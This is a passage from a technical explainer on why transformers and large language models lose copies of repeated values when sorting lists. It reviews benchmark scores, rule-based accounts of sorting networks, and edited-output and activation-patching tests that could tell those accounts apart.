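Part of the explanation is that each extra copy changes the model's final vector less as the run gets longer. Barbero and colleagues proved that if a sequence ends in a long enough run of one token, repeating that token once more changes the final vector by an arbitrarily small amount. The proof assumes that the effect of position information fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, once a run of 1s reached around 50 digits, adding another 1 changed the vector by almost as little as the computer's number format could represent.

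Precision also matters for the counting method described earlier, in which the separator gets 1/(m + 1) of the attention when there are m copies of a value. Going from 300 to 301 copies lowers this share by about 0.000011. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, neighbouring numbers of that size are about 0.000015 apart, so some neighbouring counts would round to the same share. With two or three copies of a value, the differences are far too large for this to happen.

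Barbero and colleagues found that adding a comma after every third digit kept Gemma's vectors distinct when the model had to copy a long run. The commas break up the run, but they alone don't indicate how many groups the model has written.

Language models can also stop repeating a word altogether. When older models such as LLaMA-2 had to write one word over and over, they eventually drifted into unrelated text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this to the way the models treat the first token of a text. The process has three steps:

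1. The first attention layer marks the first token.
2. The mark activates a few neurons in a later feedforward layer, which add very large numbers to the token's vector.
3. Later layers then give that token a large share of their attention, which normally helps the model to write fluently.

In a long run, the first layer marks the repeated tokens too. Attention averages value vectors, and the average of many identical vectors is the same as a single one. As the run grows, the text before it has less influence, so the layer's output approaches what it would produce for the word alone at the start of a text. In LLaMA-2, Yona and colleagues saw this happen within 500 repetitions. Switching off the neurons greatly reduced the abnormal vectors, and a targeted correction fixed the repetition problem without harming the model's other abilities.

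This failure therefore has a different cause from a lost copy in a short sorted list.

### Sorting by large language models

Herbold tested seven language models from 2024 and early 2025 on 1,440 lists each. List lengths doubled from 2 to 256, with ten lists of each length for each task. Three basic tasks used whole numbers, decimal numbers and English words, without repeats. Six more tasks used the same kinds of items, but three used lists that were already sorted and the other three used lists in which every item appeared twice.

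The published averages combine the sorted lists with the doubled ones, so they don't directly show how the models handled ties. They do set a lower limit. If a model had a perfect score on the sorted lists, its score on the doubled lists would be twice the combined average minus 1. If it made mistakes on the sorted lists, its score on the doubled ones must have been higher. The table applies this to faithfulness, the score that falls when items are missing or added:

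| Model | Reasons before answering | Basic tasks | Sorted and doubled lists combined | Doubled lists, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 0.955 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| o3-mini | yes | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.982 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.826 |
| GPT-4o mini | no | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.810 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | no | 0.904 | 0.898 | 0.796 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 0.709 | 0.803 | 0.606 |
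| DeepSeek-R1 70B | yes | 0.694 | 0.756 | 0.512 |

GPT-4o and o3-mini were at least as faithful on doubled lists as on lists without repeats. A model that wrote every item only once would score 0.75, so GPT-4o could have done this on at most about 2 percent of the doubled lists, with longer lists weighted more heavily, as in the benchmark. These two models did not follow the plain successor rule. For the other five models, the limits are too low to tell whether ties caused extra errors.

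The faithfulness of o3-mini fell on long lists of doubled English words, but it also fell on long lists of random strings without repeats. Herbold notes that these lists all take up many tokens, which suggests that the problem was length rather than ties.

Much stronger models have since replaced all seven, so the scores don't show what language models can do in late 2026. None of the studies described here separately measures a language model's accuracy at sorting lists with ties. A suitable test would compare lists of the same length and kind of item, with and without repeats, and report lost and extra copies for each.

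### Written reasoning and code

A model that reasons in writing before it answers doesn't have to produce the sorted list at once. It could first write down that the list contains three 4s and two 7s, then use these counts to write the output. This helps only if the counts are right. When Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini to break the counting tasks down into steps, with or without worked examples, its accuracy still fell rapidly with length.

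The two reasoning models in Herbold's tests had the best and the worst overall scores. DeepSeek-R1 often rewrote the list repeatedly to check it, and it could lose an item each time. Herbold looked at summaries of o3-mini's reasoning for one list of 256 items from each task. In about half of the cases, o3-mini only restated the task before answering, and it sorted all of those lists correctly.

A model that writes code can avoid the counting problem, because an ordinary sorting program keeps every copy of a repeated value. The instruction-tuned models that Veitsman and colleagues tested wrote code for the copying tasks without being asked, until the prompt included an instruction not to. o3-mini's reasoning summaries included the remark that Python's sorting function would be more convenient. A test that allows code therefore does not measure the network's own ability to sort.

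Even when a model uses code to sort, it may first have to copy the list into the program. Barbero and colleagues point out that a model can make copying errors when it prepares the input for a tool. If the model mistakes one of two equal numbers for the other and skips part of the list, the program will sort an incomplete list. A program that reads the numbers directly from a file avoids this step.

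## Which textbook properties of sorting do these failures show to be missing?

Textbooks describe sorting by several separate properties, and a network that turns [3, 1, 1, 2] into 1, 2, 3, 3 violates only some of them. This error alone therefore doesn't show that the network never learned what sorting means.

### Order and the multiset

The output 1, 2, 3, 3 is in order. So are the four wrong outputs that Qi and Zhong published, although each has lost a copy of a value. A failure on a tie therefore usually isn't evidence of a problem with order. An ordered output isn't strong evidence that a network can order values either, because even a network that only repeats one number always produces an ordered list.

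A correct sort preserves the multiset of every list, so losing a copy from even one list shows that the network doesn't do this in general. A network that succeeds on a million lists could still fail on others.

### The loop invariant

If a network writes its output from left to right, we can treat each new number as one round of selection sort. After i rounds of selection sort, the output holds the i smallest entries. The network first violates this invariant when it writes a wrong number. For example, the two smallest entries of [3, 1, 1, 2] are 1 and 1, but the network's output after two steps is 1, 2.

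We learn less from successes than from failures, because the first i numbers of a correctly sorted list are always its i smallest entries. Every network that sorts correctly therefore satisfies this part of the invariant, however it works. For example, a network that follows the rank rule handles ties but doesn't work in rounds. It could compute the last number before the first, and it keeps no record of which entries remain to be moved.

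Failing on ties shows that a network doesn't preserve selection sort's invariant, but it may well preserve a weaker one. Under the successor rule, the output always contains each distinct value up to the last one written exactly once. On lists without ties, this is the same as containing the i smallest entries after i steps. On [3, 1, 1, 2], the rule writes 1, 2, 3, and the weaker invariant holds at every step even though the second 1 is missing.

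### Stopping

When a network skips a repeated value, its output is too short, so the error can look like a fault in stopping. Given [3, 1, 1, 2], the network from which Huang and colleagues extracted a program will probably output 1, skip the second 1, then output 2 and 3 and stop one number short.

Most of the other sorting networks have no token for ending the output, so a test on ties can't show whether they would stop correctly. Awasthi and Gupta exclude the step after the last number from their proof, because the network doesn't need a prediction there. If we trace their formulas one step further on [2, 2, 2, 5], the network handles the ties correctly but would write another 2 after the 5 because it has no way to stop. No copy of 5 remains and there is no larger number, so the head that looks for a larger number spreads its attention evenly, and the network writes the most common number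 in the sequence, which is 2.

### Stability

A stable sort keeps entries with equal keys in their input order. For example, if a stable sort arranges an alphabetical list of people by age, people of the same age stay in alphabetical order.

Nobody can observe stability when sorting plain numbers. Exchanging the two 2s in [2, 5, 2] changes neither the input nor the output, so success or failure on such a list isn't evidence about stability. Correct sorting doesn't require stability either. Some versions of selection sort swap the smallest remaining entry with the first remaining one, which turns [2a, 2b, 1] into [1, 2b, 2a], reversing the two 2s.

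Labels like these make stability visible, provided that the network has to copy them without sorting by them. They should not always follow the input order:

| Input | Stable sort | Sort by number, then by label |
|---|---|---|
| 2a, 5, 2b | 2a, 2b, 5 | 2a, 2b, 5 |
| 2b, 5, 2a | 2b, 2a, 5 | 2a, 2b, 5 |

Only the second input distinguishes the two methods. In Li and McClelland's grouping task, the labels always increased along the input, so a network could have succeeded by sorting each group by label. More copies also make the test stricter, because a network that orders equal entries at random gets two copies right half the time but five copies right only once in 120 attempts on average.

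This test requires training a new network, because one trained on plain numbers has never seen a label. The result may not apply to the original network, which might not link a copy in the output to any particular copy in the input. A network that follows the rank rule never makes that link, so stability is undefined for it.

### Does a lost copy mean that the network can't count?

Different rules can lose the same copy of a repeated value. The successor rule loses it, and so does Awasthi and Gupta's construction if ε is too high, even though that construction tracks the remaining copies. Imprecise attention is another possible cause.

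Large language models provide some evidence that a network can have information about a count and still give the wrong answer. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five models how many times "apple" occurred in a list of ten copies separated by spaces. Three answered incorrectly. The smallest, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, answered 8. But a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal vectors, recovered the right number almost perfectly. Venkatesh concludes that the model has the correct count but a late feedforward layer overwrites it.

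The probe may have recovered the length of the prompt instead of the count, because its prompts contained 3 to 15 copies of a word and got longer with each copy. With the feedforward layer switched off, the model still answered 8 for ten words. In the Llama model with 3 billion weights, replacing a similar layer's output with an average gave the right answer for 8, 9 and 11 words, but not for 10, 12 or 15.

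A simpler comparison in the same study doesn't use the probe. The smallest model counted ten 1s and ten 0s correctly, though it counted ten 7s as nine. Its failure on ten words therefore didn't mean it couldn't count repeated tokens.

### Editing the output so far

To find out which rule a sorting network follows, a tester can change the output so far and see what the network writes next. Normally, the number of copies written and the number of places filled rise together. An edited output can separate them. For [2, 2, 2, 5], the rules predict:

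| Output so far | Edit | Successor rule | Remaining count | Position rule | Rank rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | none | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 2 | none | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | one 2 too many | 5 | 5 | 5 | no such place |
| 2, 2, 5 | one 2 too few | no larger value | no larger value | 5 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 2 | a 1 replaces one 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 5 | two 2s too few | no larger value | no larger value | 5 | 2 |

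Without an edit, only the successor rule differs from the others, because it moves on to the next value too early. Adding a 2 to the output does little to distinguish the rest, because once the output has more 2s than the list, every rule that still gives an answer gives 5.

The output 1, 2, 2 is more useful because it fills three places but contains only two 2s. The remaining-count rule gives another 2 next, while the position and rank rules depend on the place and give 5. The output 2, 5 distinguishes the position rule from the rank rule. The position rule continues from the last number and, since nothing is larger than 5, fills the empty places with more 5s. The rank rule doesn't use the last number and gives 2, the correct value for the next place.

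A real network also outputs something where the table has no value, so a 5 after 2, 2, 5 could just be a default. The tester should therefore rely on combinations of rows. The tester can also replace 1, 2, 2 with 5, 2, 2, which doesn't change the predictions of any of the four rules. If the network's answer changes, none of the rules fully describes its behavior on edited outputs.

After 2, 2, 5, no next number can both keep the output in order and restore the missing 2, so a correct sort is no longer possible. Selection sort tracks the entries not yet written, so it would write the missing 2, which restores the multiset but breaks the order. The position and rank rules keep the order but leave out the 2. The remaining-count rule checks only the current number, so it never returns to write the missing 2.

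The output 2, 2, 2, 2 can also test what makes a network with an end token stop. If the network stops after a fixed number of places, it should stop after the fourth 2. If it stops only once it has written the largest value, it should continue until it writes 5.

The test doesn't work on networks without a causal mask, which don't receive any earlier output.

### Why training leaves the answer open

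Edited outputs never occur in training, where the network always receives the correct numbers so far. The average training loss is

− Σ P(s, v) · log q(v | s)

where P(s, v) is the probability that the sequence s occurs in training with v as the next token, and q(v | s) is the probability that the network gives to v. If s never occurs, its terms are zero, whatever the network predicts. For a network trained only on different numbers, this applies to every list with a tie, edited or not.

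In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) make this argument about language models in general. They trained transformers on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. These strings follow one rule about order and another about counts. The researchers then gave the networks beginnings that broke the order rule, such as abaa, and checked whether the completed strings still had equal numbers of a's and b's. On average over 20 networks, 43.7 percent of the strings did. Two other training methods, one with additional helpful examples and one with misleading ones, produced networks with the same test loss but very different results on these beginnings.

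*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the wider problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere.

In the sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues, all trained on the same task, raising the typical size of the second layer's starting weights from 0.01 to 0.013 increased the share of networks that depended on that layer's attention from 26 to 100 percent. Raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead reduced that share to zero. An edited-output test on one network is therefore weak evidence about others trained on the same lists, and testers should repeat it on networks trained from several sets of starting weights.

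### The closest published test

No one appears to have published the edited-output test on a sorting network. The closest experiment is in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024), which continued the work on strings of a's and b's. The beginning bbaab, for example, breaks the order rule, but adding one a makes the numbers of a's and b's equal.

In tests by Mészáros and colleagues, transformers restored equal counts in 66 percent of cases, compared with 15 percent for a model that chooses letters at random. With three letters in equal numbers, as in aabbcc, they succeeded in 19 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent for random choice. The transformer figures are averages of the highest accuracy each of five networks reached, so they somewhat overstate typical performance.

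The letters that the transformers added were always in the right order among themselves. During training, a transformer first learned to put a's before b's, and only later to write as many b's as a's. Qi and Zhong's wrong outputs similarly kept the order but lost a copy. The two tests aren't equivalent, though, because Mészáros and colleagues broke the order and checked the counts of the whole string, while the sorting test changes the counts and checks the next number.

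### Changing a count inside a network

Researchers can also intervene inside a network with activation patching, in which they copy internal vectors from one run into another and see whether the output changes accordingly. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) used this method on language models that had to count items in long texts. The researchers copied the vector at the answer position between prompts with different counts, one layer at a time, and measured how often the answer followed the copied count. They conclude that this vector supports the final answer.

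Similar interventions have changed counts in models that process images. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), copying one object's middle-layer vector from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), researchers used a probe to find a direction in a model's internal vectors corresponding to the count. Shifting the vectors along that direction improved counting by about 6 to 8 percentage points on two of four sets of images, and by more on others.

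Such experiments need good controls. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) describes an attempt to change how often text-to-speech models repeat something. Vectors from an unrelated item changed the number of repetitions 1.34 times as much as vectors from an item with a different count. The method disrupted the models in general, so the paper draws no causal conclusion.

It also matters which part of the network receives the changed vectors. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) removed a direction found by a probe, but passed the changed vectors only through the final output step. This can show that the output step uses the direction, but not that earlier layers do.

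Gatmiry and colleagues intervened in sorting networks, though not on counts. When they forced the second attention layer of their two-stage networks to attend to a chosen number, the networks almost always wrote that number. A test of the remaining count could use these two sequences:

| Sequence | Copies of 2 still due | Correct next number |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 5, separator, 2, 2 | 1 | 2 |
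| 2, 2, 7, 7, separator, 2, 2 | 0 | 7 |

Suppose a researcher copies the vector at the last 2 from the lower sequence into the upper one. If the network then outputs 7, the vector contained the finished answer. If it outputs 5, the vector contained only the information that no more 2s were due, and the network found the next larger number in its own list. If it still outputs 2, the information may be somewhere else. In Awasthi and Gupta's construction, for example, one head of the second layer detects whether copies remain while the other finds the next number, so the researcher would have to copy the first head's output alone.

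### Two meanings of "invariant"

An "invariant" of a network can mean a relation between the list and the output so far that every new number preserves. This fits a causal network fairly well, because generation is a loop in which the network writes a number, adds it to the sequence, and starts the next step. The network doesn't have to store the entries it hasn't written yet, since it can work them out again from the list and the output. The work of Huang and colleagues also supports this use of "invariant", because if a short program makes nearly the same predictions as a network, we can ask what that program preserves. But they couldn't extract such programs from networks that failed on longer inputs, and they suggest that these networks work in a more entangled way.

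In its stricter sense, "invariant" is a term from proofs about programs with explicit variables. Selection sort has a variable for the entries still to be sorted, and a programmer can use its invariant to prove that each round leaves the program in a correct state. A transformer has no such variable unless training happens to produce something equivalent. Under the rank rule, no step depends on the one before it. Saying that such a network lacks the invariant suggests that it is missing a necessary part, but it can sort ties without the invariant.

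Editing a network's output can show which meaning applies to it. If the network writes another 2 after both 1, 2, 2 and 5, 2, 2, the number of missing copies seems to affect what it writes, and the invariant describes part of how it sorts. If its answers depend only on position, the invariant is true of its correct outputs but isn't part of how it produces them.
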